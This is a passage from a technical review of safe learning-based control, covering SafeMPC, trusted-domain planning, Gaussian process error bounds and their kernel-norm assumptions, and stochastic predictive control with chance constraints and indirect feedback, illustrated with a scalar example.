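Every constant in it belongs to a function the designer knows. The unknown system's smoothness now enters only through $\beta$. This avoids estimating $L_g$ but makes the guarantee depend on the kernel-norm assumption alone. For the remaining constants, Koller and colleagues refer to Wood and Zhang's method, which gives an estimate rather than a proven bound, even when the function is known.

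The planner repeats this calculation for each step, with feedback gains fixed in advance. As in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, every plan must end in a terminal set with a safe backup controller. If the planner finds no new plan, the machine follows its last one to that set. By the theorem, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Koller and colleagues saw the effect of growing margins when they let their controller explore a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from 25 samples, and measured how informative its data were. With a one-step plan, the controller could barely leave the terminal set. Four-step plans worked best, and with five steps the accumulated uncertainty made the controller too cautious.

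They then trained controllers to move a simulated cart along a rail while balancing a pole, in six repetitions of eight episodes. SafeMPC, with two-step safety plans, had no failures. A comparison controller, which used approximate chance constraints and no backup plan, failed in 87.5%, 10.4% and 18.7% of runs with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. SafeMPC also planned a separate trajectory for performance over the same horizons. Its cost was 661 at 10 steps and 163 at 15 steps, compared with 164 and 153 for the comparison controller's successful runs.

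These results support the backup plan but test the error bound less directly. Koller and colleagues set $\beta=2$ because the theoretical value can be too conservative, so the theorem's probability guarantee doesn't apply to the runs. They also designed the backup controllers by linearising the true equations around the upright position, and a designer with only a learned model wouldn't have those equations.

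### Planning only where the data are

Knuth and colleagues reduce the cost of coverage by restricting the planner to a trusted domain, made up of balls of radius $r$ around the data points. The error there is at most $\varepsilon=L_e r+e_T$. To be sure that the machine stays in the domain, the planner must keep a distance of $\varepsilon$ from its edge, which is possible within a single ball only if $r>\varepsilon$. Rearranging gives

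$$r>\frac{e_T}{1-L_e},\qquad L_e<1 .$$

With $e_T=0.05$, $L_e=0.2$ and $r=0.1$, the error bound is 0.07, so every planned point must lie within 0.03 of a data point. If $L_e\ge 1$, enlarging the balls increases the error bound by at least as much as the radius, and the method reports failure.

They prevent errors from growing along the plan by requiring the action to have at least as many variables as the state, which rules out cars and ordinary quadrotors. The controller can then choose an action that, according to the model, returns the machine to the plan in one step. The real state therefore stays within $\varepsilon$ of the plan, just as the gain of $-1.2$ holds the scalar system within one step's error. The model must also be linear in the action, and the planner checks that the actuators can supply the correction. This check uses the Lipschitz constants of the model's two parts, so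 the method needs three constants in all. If each estimate holds with probability $\rho=0.975$ and the samples are independent, all three hold with probability $0.975^3$, or 92.7%.

| Simulated system | Training points | Estimated error constant, without margin | Error bound $\varepsilon$ | Largest tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 9,000 | 0.117 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
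| Fully actuated quadrotor | 9 million | 0.205 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Seven-joint arm | 2,475 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Seven-joint arm with obstacle | 15,266 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

The quadrotor has six state variables and six actions, so nine million points amount to fewer than four per dimension. The data for the arm came from expert movements and small variations on them, so the trusted domain covers only a narrow part of the arm's range. In both cases, so few points are sufficient because the error constant is small. A planner that ignored the trusted domain did much worse, with an average maximum error of 8.7 on the test system and collisions in the obstacle tests.

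The tracking error stayed below the bound in every reported run, but came within about 7% of it in two of the four tests. Like the 240 quadrotor episodes of Wabersich and Zeilinger, these runs are weak evidence for the stated probability, here 92.7%, because they share only four sets of estimated constants. The way the method chooses $r$ also makes this figure less reliable. The method enlarges the balls and re-estimates $L_e$ until $r>\varepsilon$. An estimate that happens to be too low ends the search early, so the final estimate is more likely to be too low than a single estimate would be.

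## Gaussian process error bounds and the norm they assume

SafeMPC bounded the model error by $\beta\sigma$, and its designers set $\beta=2$. This kind of bound comes from Gaussian process regression, which gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every point $x$. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that expresses how closely the values at two points are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, whose length-scale $\ell$ sets the distance over which values stay similar. Given measurements $y$,

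$$\mu(x)=k_N(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_N(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_N(x).$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points, $k_N(x)$ holds those between $x$ and the data points, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the regression assumes. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the data points are, so surprising measurements don't increase it.

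### The bound and its constants

A safety proof needs a statement about the one true function $f$, which in a filter is the part of the dynamics that the prior model leaves out. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved a bound of this kind, and Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, tightened it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at all points and after any number of measurements,

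$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x),\qquad \beta=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

Because it holds everywhere at once, it can supply the confidence map of the predictive safety filter. It has four constants.

- $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$ in the kernel's function space.
- $R$ limits the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian. This means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Zero-mean noise between $-R$ and $R$ qualifies.
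- $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain, the most that any set of $N$ measurements could reveal about $f$. It is the largest possible value of $\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K/\lambda)$.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the noise in the data makes the bound fail. The function itself is not random.

The kernel's function space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, consists of weighted sums $f=\sum_i\alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. Large or rapidly varying functions have a large norm. With the squared exponential kernel, $|f(x)|$ never exceeds the norm, and the Lipschitz constant is at most the norm divided by $\ell$. A norm bound therefore implies a Lipschitz bound, but a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have an infinite norm.

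The proof splits the error into a part that is at most $B\sigma(x)$, which would be the whole error if the measurements were noise-free, and a part due to noise, which the second term of $\beta$ covers. Srinivas and colleagues' version has much larger constants. For 100 measurements with noise of at most 1, and with $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=5$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, it multiplies $\sigma$ by about 1,083, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula multiplies it by 5.6.

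### Doubling the norm in the scalar example

Suppose the scalar system is $x^+=1.2x+u+g(x)$, without noise, and one measurement at $x=0$ shows no model error. With a squared exponential kernel and $\ell=1$, the predicted error is zero everywhere, $\sigma(x)=\sqrt{1-e^{-x^2}}$ and $\beta=B$. An interval of half-width $r$ is then safe if

$$1.2r-0.3+B\,\sigma(r)\le r .$$

| Assumed norm $B$ | Safe half-width, one measurement at 0 | Safe half-width, measurements at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 |
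|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column assumes that all three measurements show zero error. More data make $B$ less important, but the designer must be able to collect the data safely. The point 0.5 is inside the first safe interval for $B=0.4$ but outside it for $B=0.8$, so with $B=0.8$ the designer would have to start with measurements closer to 0.

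Underestimating the norm is dangerous. If the designer assumes a norm of 0.4 and the true norm is 0.8, the filter accepts a state of 0.52 after one measurement, even though the model error there can be 0.39, twice what the filter allows for.

### Whether the premises hold

The theorem assumes that $f$ belongs to the kernel's function space, but some very simple errors don't. A constant bias of 0.15 has a Lipschitz constant of zero but an infinite norm, because the squared exponential kernel's space contains no constant function except zero. A slope error such as $0.05x$ also has an infinite norm. The designer can fix this by adding a constant and a linear term to the kernel.

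The space also excludes functions that are typical under the regression's prior. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process has infinite norm with probability one. A designer can assume either that $f$ is such a draw or that its norm is at most $B$, but neither assumption implies the other.

Even if $f$ belongs to the space, the designer still needs a number for $B$. Noise-free data give only a lower bound on the norm, $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, which is the smallest norm of any function that fits them. If the designer measures the constant bias of 0.15 at −1, 0 and 1, the bound is only 0.20, although the true norm is infinite. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known formulas for the norm, including one that penalises high frequencies, but finds no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge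 into a numerical upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a bound on the norm and doubling it when necessary. They wanted to find a function's maximum with few wasted trials, and an early guess that is too low only adds some trials to that search. In a safety filter, such a guess could cause a crash before the designer has any reason to double it.

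The assumption about noise is easier to interpret, but it can also fail. It requires the noise to have zero mean given everything that happened before. A gust that lasts for many steps violates this condition, and the regression may fit its effect as a property of the machine.

### Setting β by hand

Designers usually choose $\beta$ themselves, because the theoretical value is often too large to be useful and $B$ is unknown. Fiedler and colleagues list papers that set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4. Srinivas and colleagues cut their theoretical multiplier by more than half in an experiment because this improved their algorithm's performance. A value chosen this way may work well, but the theorem no longer gives a probability that the bound holds.

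Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying one setting at a time. It should try only settings known, at the chosen confidence level, to perform above a threshold. SafeOpt uses the same bound to decide what is safe, though it is not a filter for a moving machine.

They first generated 100 functions with norm 10 and fitted each one to 10,000 random data sets. With $\beta=2$, the true function left the bound somewhere in 27% of cases on average, but this rate varied widely between functions. The data points lay between 0 and 1, while they checked the bound from −2 to 2, so the figure includes a large region without data. The tests of SafeOpt itself are more informative. Each setting below had 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions, again with norm 10.

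| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a safety violation | Violations for the worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| $B=2.5$, too low | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| $B=10$, correct | 30.4% | 0 | 0 |
| $B=20$, too high | 68.3% | 0 | 0 |

The runs with a computed $\beta$ aimed for a failure probability of at most 1% for every function, so the average of 0.86% for $B=2.5$ is misleading, because individual functions could still have exceeded 1%. Overestimating $B$ is safe, but doubling the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never started. The correct value was known only because the functions were artificial.

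### A smaller bound that still needs B

The information gain $\gamma$ is a worst case over all possible sets of data points, and for most kernels only its growth rate is known. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, avoid it by using the actual data points. In the corrected form that the 2024 paper gives, for $\lambda\le 1$, their multiplier is

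$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K/\lambda)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The 2021 formula lacks both divisions by $\lambda$, so its bound is too small when $\lambda$ is below 1. Suppose $f$ is zero, $B=0$, $\lambda=0.01$ and there is one measurement with normal noise of standard deviation $R$. The bound that should hold with 99% probability then holds at most 25% of the time.

The corrected formula also shows how far a hand-set $\beta$ is from the theory. If the regression assumes the right noise variance, so that $\lambda=R^2$, then for $\beta=2$ the theorem can guarantee at most a $1-e^{-2}$ probability, about 86%, that the error bound holds, even with $B=0$ and no data. The true probability may be higher because the formula is conservative.

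In the 2021 tests, with 50 measurements and a known norm of 2, the printed formula gave multipliers between 4.20 and 4.98 for failure probabilities from 10% down to 0.01%. The bound contained the true function in every run. These multipliers are close to the hand-set ones, so a designer who knows $B$ may have little reason to set $\beta$ by hand.

Fiedler and colleagues also used the bound in a robust predictive controller for a mass on a spring with unknown friction. They took the interval $\mu(x)\pm\beta\sigma(x)$ as a state-dependent disturbance set, and the controller had to tighten its constraints much less than with the original friction limit of ±7. Some of this gain comes from the assumption about the norm alone. The kernel had a maximum of 4 and the friction function had a norm of 2, which limits the friction's magnitude to $2\sqrt4=4$ before any measurement.

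### A wrong or unknown length-scale

All these results assume that the designer has the right kernel, including its length-scale. Fiedler and colleagues tested the bounds with a length-scale of 0.5 on 50 functions generated with 0.2, which they built from the space's basis functions. The bounds failed more often than allowed for 6 of the functions at a 1% limit and for 13 at a 0.01% limit. When the functions were built the usual way, as sums of kernel functions, the bounds stayed within both limits for all 50, so a test using only such sums would have missed the problem.

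A length-scale that is too short is less dangerous, because the space still contains the true function. But for the squared exponential kernel, the function's norm can grow by a factor of up to $(\tilde\ell/\ell)^{d/2}$, where $\tilde\ell$ is the true length-scale and $d$ the number of inputs, so $B$ must grow by that factor too. Halving the length-scale for a model with six inputs can require a $B$ eight times as large. The 2021 paper concludes instead that the bound holds without change for this kernel.

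The paper's robust bound allows for a limited difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. In the test with the wrong length-scale, it contained every function, but its average width was about 95. A function with norm 2 always stays between −2 and 2, so this bound was useless.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) instead estimates a range of plausible length-scales.

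1. Choose a prior distribution over length-scales and update it with the data.
2. Find a lower limit $\vartheta'$ and an upper limit $\vartheta''$ that together contain the true length-scales with the desired probability.
3. Use the standard deviation for $\vartheta'$, which is larger away from the data, and increase the multiplier to cover every length-scale in the range.

This replaces $B$ with the assumption that $f$ is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose length-scales follow the chosen prior. Capone and colleagues say they see no equally direct way to narrow the range under the norm assumption.

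The general formula can be very conservative. It multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{\prod_i\vartheta_i''/\vartheta_i'}$, which is 16 if each of four length-scales is known only to within a factor of 4. Before this scaling, it also adds $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$ to the bound's multiplier, where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 measurements of size 1 with noise of 0.1, this term is 200. One suggested remedy is to replace the term with a smaller value if predictions for different length-scales are similar at test points, but this check doesn't cover the points in between. In the paper's experiments, the method performed significantly better than ordinary Gaussian process bounds.

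### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 paper removes the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the performance function and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. After measuring $y$ at $x$, it accepts another setting $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,\|x-x'\|\ge h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. With $y=0.5$, $E=0.1$, $L=2$ and $h=0$, every setting within 0.2 of $x$ is safe. The guarantee is deterministic. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or a hand-set $\beta$ can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

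In the test with 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. It also found better settings on average than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. But the researchers calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10%, which a designer with a real machine couldn't do. They also don't prove that the algorithm explores everything it safely could.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is fair if both must come from data. Fiedler and colleagues also reject estimating $L$ from data, because collecting the data would already require safe settings. They argue for $L$ because it limits a rate of change, and engineers sometimes know such a limit from the physics of the machine.

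### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm during operation, so the designer no longer has to supply $B$, but it still assumes that $f$ belongs to the kernel's space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, as well as giving a statistical guarantee that the estimate is high enough.

Knowing that a function belongs to the kernel's space isn't enough to guarantee, with some probability, that an estimate of its norm exceeds the true norm. For any finite data set, the space of a squared exponential kernel contains functions that fit the data exactly and have arbitrarily large norms. The guarantee therefore needs a further assumption about which of these functions are likely. This assumption replaces the norm bound $B$, and it fails if the machine has a sharp feature that is rare among the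 functions assumed to be likely.

### Bounds that use the norm more efficiently

Another approach keeps $B$ and looks for the tightest bound it allows. In the noise-free case, the measurements already account for part of the permitted norm, and only the rest can cause errors elsewhere:

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\sqrt{B^2-y^\top K^{-1}y}\;\sigma(x).$$

If $B=0.2$ and one measurement shows an error of 0.15, the multiplier falls from 0.2 to 0.13. A negative number under the root would mean that the assumed norm is inconsistent with the data.

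*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes optimal bounds for noisy data by convex optimisation, assuming a limit on the noise in each measurement. In one test with data on a grid, doubling the assumed norm from 1,200 to 2,400 widened the optimal bound by 20%, from 20.3 to 24.4, while the Gaussian process bound grew from 1,090 to 2,158. Doubling the assumed noise limit widened the optimal bound by 79%. With enough data, a designer can therefore assume a much larger norm without widening the optimal bound much, and the noise limit becomes the more important assumption.

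*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) replaces the limit on each measurement's noise with a limit on the total energy of the noise. Its formula has the same structure as the noise-free one, with the noise energy added to the squared norm under the root. The paper calculates a bound for every value of the regression's noise parameter and uses the tightest. The designer still has to supply both a norm limit and a noise limit.

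*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) reports that its bounds covered over 99% of test points and were tighter than those of competing methods. This is useful evidence about typical prediction errors, but it does not show that the bounds hold at every state simultaneously, as a filter's proof requires.

### Whether any method can do without a prior assumption

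All of these methods must rely on a prior assumption, because finite data can refute an error bound but not confirm it. Some assumptions are easier for an engineer to justify than others. The physics of a machine may limit how fast its response changes or how large its sensor noise is, but it rarely indicates a value for the norm in a kernel's function space. A Lipschitz limit is therefore preferable for a filter if the designer can derive one. Otherwise, an optimal kernel bound is a reasonable alternative when there is plenty of data and the norm is set generously, since overestimating the norm then loosens the bound relatively little.

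## Distributional assumptions in stochastic predictive control

A disturbance set specifies which errors are possible but not how often they occur. Some noise has no clear upper limit, and engineers may know its typical size much better than its extremes. Suppose the noise in the scalar example is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, and independent across steps. Its magnitude exceeds 0.1 in 4.6% of steps, so a robust proof for $|w|\le 0.1$ covers only about 1% of 100-step runs in full. Stochastic predictive control instead uses the noise distribution and accepts a small probability of violating the constraints.

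### Chance constraints and probabilistic reachable sets

A chance constraint is a constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, require

$$\Pr\big(x(k)\in X\mid x(0)\big)\ge p_x,\qquad \Pr\big(u(k)\in U\mid x(0)\big)\ge p_u$$

at every time $k$. This is the stage-wise guarantee from the first section. The condition on $x(0)$ means that the probability is the one an observer would calculate at the start, before any noise has occurred.

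To turn this into limits for a plan, the designer uses the split from tube MPC, in which the deviation $e$ from the planned state $z$ follows $e^+=(A+BK)e+w$. A set $R_n$ is a probabilistic reachable set for step $n$ if

$$\Pr\big(e(n)\in R_n\mid e(0)\big)\ge p .$$

$R_n$ serves as the tube. If the planned state keeps a margin of $R_n$ from the limits, the true state stays within the limits with probability at least $p$.

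For independent noise, the covariance of the deviation can be computed from the noise covariance, and the set can be an ellipsoid, $e^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}e\le\tilde p$. The size $\tilde p$ depends on what the designer knows about the distribution. For Gaussian noise, it is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. If the designer knows only the mean and the variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives $\tilde p=n_x/(1-p)$, where $n_x$ is the number of state variables. At 95%, the Gaussian and Chebyshev values are 3.84 and 20 for one variable, and 18.3 and 200 for ten.

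### What the shape of the distribution is worth

In the scalar example with gain $-0.7$, the variance $s^2$ of the deviation converges to the solution of $s^2=0.25s^2+0.0025$, so the standard deviation is $s=0.0577$. The table gives the margin a plan must keep under different assumptions about the noise.

| Assumption about the noise | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
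| Sub-Gaussian, with the same scale | 0.157 | 0.188 | 0.225 |
| Never above 0.1 (robust tube) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the variance is known (Chebyshev) | 0.258 | 0.577 | 1.83 |

At 95%, the margin is 0.113 if the noise is known to be Gaussian and 0.258, from Chebyshev's inequality, if only its variance is known. The Chebyshev margin is wider than the one needed when the noise has a hard limit of 0.1. At 99.9%, it exceeds the permitted range, so no plan exists. The Gaussian margin grows slowly, but it still loses its advantage under a joint guarantee. For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, the union bound requires 99.95% per step, which raises the Gaussian margin to 0.201, about the same as the robust tube's.

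Guarantees at high probability levels also depend more on the assumed shape of the noise distribution. Suppose the noise is zero in 96% of steps and otherwise $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ with equal probability, so its standard deviation is again 0.05. The deviation then exceeds 0.113 in about 8% of steps, compared with 5% under the Gaussian assumption, but it exceeds 0.190 in almost 4% of steps, compared with 0.1%.

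### Why unbounded noise leaves the filter without a plan

A natural design starts each new plan at the measured state and requires every planned step to satisfy its limits with 95% probability. In the scalar example, the predicted next state may be as far out as 0.902, because 1.96 standard deviations of one step's noise are 0.098. If the controller keeps pushing the prediction to that limit, the state passes 1 in 2.5% of steps. The current state then violates its constraint with certainty, so the planning problem has no solution. In runs of 100 steps, 92% hit this failure at least once.

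Even small noise can break the usual proof that a feasible plan will exist at the next step, which reuses the old plan shifted forward by one step. With a growing tube, the margin increases along the plan by exactly enough to absorb the effect of one bounded error. Probabilistic margins grow more slowly because they are computed by adding variances rather than worst-case errors. The Gaussian margins are 0.098, 0.110 and 0.112 for the first three steps. If the old plan left only the required margin at the second step, any outward noise above 0.023 makes the shifted plan infeasible, which occurs in almost a third of steps. Another feasible plan may exist, but the proof no longer guarantees one.

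### Bounds, recovery rules and discounting

One remedy is to assume that the noise is bounded and tighten the constraints robustly. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) note in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* that several methods replace a Gaussian with a truncated one, which essentially makes them robust MPC. How much the constraints must be tightened depends on how long the bound has to hold. For a 95% chance that Gaussian noise stays within the bound for a whole run, the scalar example needs the following values.

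| Length of run | Required bound $\bar w$ | Half-width of the safe interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.174 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.228 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.272 | no safe interval |

At ten steps per second, the last row corresponds to 28 hours of operation. In return, this approach gives a joint guarantee, which the chance constraints above don't.

Other methods let the problem become infeasible and then apply a recovery rule. For example, the controller can start from the measured state if that gives a solution, and from the state predicted by the previous plan if not. Hewing and colleagues point out that recovery rules usually lose the strict guarantee for the running system. An earlier method restored the guarantee for the example rule above, but only for independent noise with a single-peaked density and for symmetric reachable sets.

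A third group changes the constraint. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* limits a weighted sum of violation probabilities,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Pr\big(\|Cx_k\|\ge t\big)\le \varepsilon,\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where $\|Cx\|<t$ describes the safe states. At each step, the controller shifts its old plan, corrects it for the noise it has just observed and calculates how large a risk budget this plan needs. That value becomes the new limit, so the problem always has a solution. According to the paper, the original constraint still holds as seen from the start, for any independent noise with the stated mean and variance.

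Because of the discounting, this guarantee is weak for a machine that runs for a long time. With $\gamma=0.9$, a constant 5% risk of violation at each step uses a budget of 0.5, but the same budget would also allow a violation at every step from step 29 on if there were none earlier.

### Indirect feedback

Hewing and colleagues keep the chance constraints undiscounted and place no limit on the noise. Their idea is to remove the measured state from the constraints. Their controller minimises a performance cost, but the proofs of feasibility and constraint satisfaction don't use the cost, so the same constraints work in a safety filter:

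$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ & \|u_{\text{prop}}-v_0-K(x(k)-z(k))\| \\
\text{subject to}\ & z_0=z(k),\quad z_{i+1}=Az_i+Bv_i,\\
& z_i\in X\ominus R^x_{k+i},\quad v_i\in U\ominus R^u_{k+i}\quad(i=0,\dots,N-1),\\
& z_N\in Z_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\ominus$ means that the first set is shrunk by the second, so the plan keeps a margin from the first set's edge. At the start, $z(0)=x(0)$. Afterwards, $z(k)$ is the state that the previous plan predicted for time $k$, regardless of the machine's actual state. The measurement therefore influences the plan only through the objective, which is why the method is called indirect feedback. The filter applies $u(k)=v_0^*+K(x(k)-z(k))$. The terminal set $Z_f$ must be invariant for the model without noise and satisfy the tightened constraints for all later times.

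The proof has three steps.

1. A plan always exists. Suppose there is one at time $k$. The next problem starts at $z_1^*$, exactly where the old plan put it, so the filter can drop the first action and append the terminal controller's action. The margins depend on the absolute time $k+i$, so each planned state faces the same limit as before. No noise appears in any constraint, and even an enormous gust can't make the problem infeasible.
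2. The deviation stays linear. Subtracting $z(k+1)=Az(k)+Bv_0^*$ from the true dynamics gives
$$e(k+1)=(A+BK)\,e(k)+w(k),\qquad e(0)=0 .$$
The optimiser is a complicated nonlinear function of the state, but its choices cancel. The designer can therefore calculate the distribution of $e(k)$ in advance, for any controller.
3. The chance constraint follows. The planned state keeps the margin $R^x_k$ in every run, and the deviation lies in $R^x_k$ with probability at least $p_x$. Whenever it does, $x(k)=z(k)+e(k)$ lies in $X$. The plan may depend on past noise and so be correlated with the deviation, but this doesn't matter because the margin holds for every plan.

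The input constraint follows in the same way.

In the scalar example at $x=0.5$, with a proposed action of 0.3 and Gaussian margins at 95%, the filter accepts the action and plans for a next state of $0.6+0.3=0.9$. Noise of 0.15, three standard deviations, then puts the machine at 1.05. The constant-tube filter might have no plan here, but this filter continues from the planned state of 0.9. It can choose $v=-0.19$, which moves the plan to 0.89, and add a correction of $-0.7\cdot0.15=-0.105$. The total input of $-0.295$ brings the machine to 0.965.

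The noise assumption also determines which starting states the filter accepts. If the input must also meet its limit with 95% probability, the Gaussian design accepts any starting state in $|x|\le1$, given a long enough horizon. The Chebyshev design accepts only $|x|\le0.768$, mainly because it reserves 0.18 of the 0.3 input for corrections.

A motor's limit, however, must hold at every step, not just with a chosen probability. If the noise in the example had been 0.2, the filter would have commanded $-0.33$ and the motor would have delivered $-0.3$. The deviation would then be 0.13 instead of 0.1, and the equation in step 2 would no longer hold. Hewing and colleagues say that hard input limits generally require bounded noise. The machine in the example is also unstable, and beyond $|x|=1.5$ even full correction can't stop the state from growing. Gaussian noise will eventually push the state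 there, so no controller can meet a 95% constraint for this machine forever, though one that stays close to the set point may run for a very long time before that happens.

### The risk after an unlucky start

The main objection to indirect feedback is that its guarantee is conditioned only on the first state. Suppose the plan stays at its limit of 0.887 and the deviation has reached 0.113, so the machine is exactly at 1. If the plan stays there, the chance of a violation at the next step is 13%. The constraints allow this because runs rarely reach such a state and the average chance of a violation over all runs remains below 5%. An operator watching this particular machine may care little about that average. Knaup and Tsiotras also criticise the method because its constraints ignore the latest measurement.

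No method can guarantee a 95% chance of staying within the limit from every state. From a state of 1.2, full correction gives a predicted next state of 1.14, and the chance that the actual next state is within the limit is about 0.3%. A constraint requiring 95% from the current state would have no solution there. A filter should still reduce the risk where it can, but indirect feedback doesn't require it to.

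Hewing and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the objective when the prediction from the measured state leaves the tightened limits. This preserves the guarantee because the constraints don't change. They tested it on a simulated mass whose speed had to stay within 3 in at least 80% of cases, with 1,000 runs per controller. The table gives the highest share of runs that violated the limit at any one time. In the right-hand column, the actuator had a fifth of the strength the controllers assumed.

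| Controller | Correct model | Weak actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Plan ignores measurements entirely | 10.3% | 21.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Indirect feedback with penalty | not tested | 11.3% |
| Restart from the measured state when feasible | 6.9% | 11.0% |

With the correct model, violations stayed near or below 10%, not 20%, probably because the margin covers deviations in both directions while the mass approached only one of its two speed limits. The unused half of the margin absorbed most of the weak actuator's effect, so the 19.8% is partly due to luck. The penalty reduced violations by more than 40%, but the cost was 28% higher than with plain indirect feedback.

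Teutsch and Leibold (2026) answer the objection in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances*. Their controller starts each prediction from the measured state whenever this gives a feasible optimization problem, and otherwise from the previously predicted state. The chance constraint then holds conditioned on the last measurement that gave a feasible problem, which is usually recent.

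This helps, but the 95% probability is conditional only on what was known at the last feasible measurement. If that measurement is two steps old, the one in between was infeasible, which already shows that the noise was unfavorable. In the scalar example, if the plan is at its limit and noise has just pushed the state past 1, the chance of another violation at the next step is about 15%.

### Nonlinear systems

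With nonlinear dynamics, the optimiser's choices no longer cancel in step 2, so the deviation depends on the plan. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, therefore look for reachable sets that hold for every possible sequence of decisions based on past noise. They obtain them from a contraction metric, a distance measure that supplies an incremental Lyapunov function like those for nonlinear tubes. Here the function $V(x,z)$ is a squared distance, and its decrease holds only on average:

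$$\mathbb E\big[V(x^+,z^+)\big]\le\rho\,V(x,z)+\bar\omega,\qquad \rho<1,$$

where $\bar\omega$ depends on the noise covariance. The derivation expands the squared distance after one step into a term from the old distance, a term from the noise and a cross term. The cross term vanishes on average because the noise has zero mean and is independent of the past.

Repeating the inequality bounds the expected squared distance after $k$ steps. Chebyshev's inequality isn't available in its usual form, since the deviation of a nonlinear system needn't have zero mean. Markov's inequality only needs a non-negative quantity, and it gives

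$$\Pr\Big(V(x(k),z(k))\le\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\bar\omega}{1-p}\Big)\ge p .$$

For the scalar system with feedback, $\rho=0.25$ and $\bar\omega=0.0025$, so the bound at 95% approaches $0.258^2$, which gives the Chebyshev margin again. The method therefore extends to nonlinear systems without further loss in this case, but it can't use knowledge of the noise's shape.

Its basic version also keeps hard input limits and uses no feedback on the deviation, so deviations must shrink on their own. They grow in the scalar system, which has a slope of 1.2. Köhler and Zeilinger describe a variant for unstable systems that adds feedback and relaxes the input limits to chance constraints.

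The test system was a simulated chain of three masses with springs, dampers and friction. With the same noise covariance, the expected squared deviation was about 50 times larger under strong periodic forcing than without any input. A margin tuned on simulations without input would therefore have been far too small. The theoretical bound held for both inputs and all seven noise distributions tested. It was also conservative, since the highest violation rate in the closed-loop test was 0.17%, compared with a permitted 5%.

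### Time-varying and unknown models

Knaup and Tsiotras study linear systems whose matrices change over time within a known set. Their controller carries over the predicted mean and covariance of the state and optimises the feedback gains together with the plan. At the end of the plan, the mean must lie in a terminal set and the covariance must stay below a terminal covariance. A single feedback rule must then preserve both conditions for every matrix in the known set. If the slope in the scalar example can vary between 1.1 and 1.3, the gain $-0.7$ gives a closed-loop factor of up to 0.6. The terminal variance must then be at least $0.0025/(1-0.36)=0.0039$, and the Gaussian margin at 95% rises from 0.113 to 0.122.

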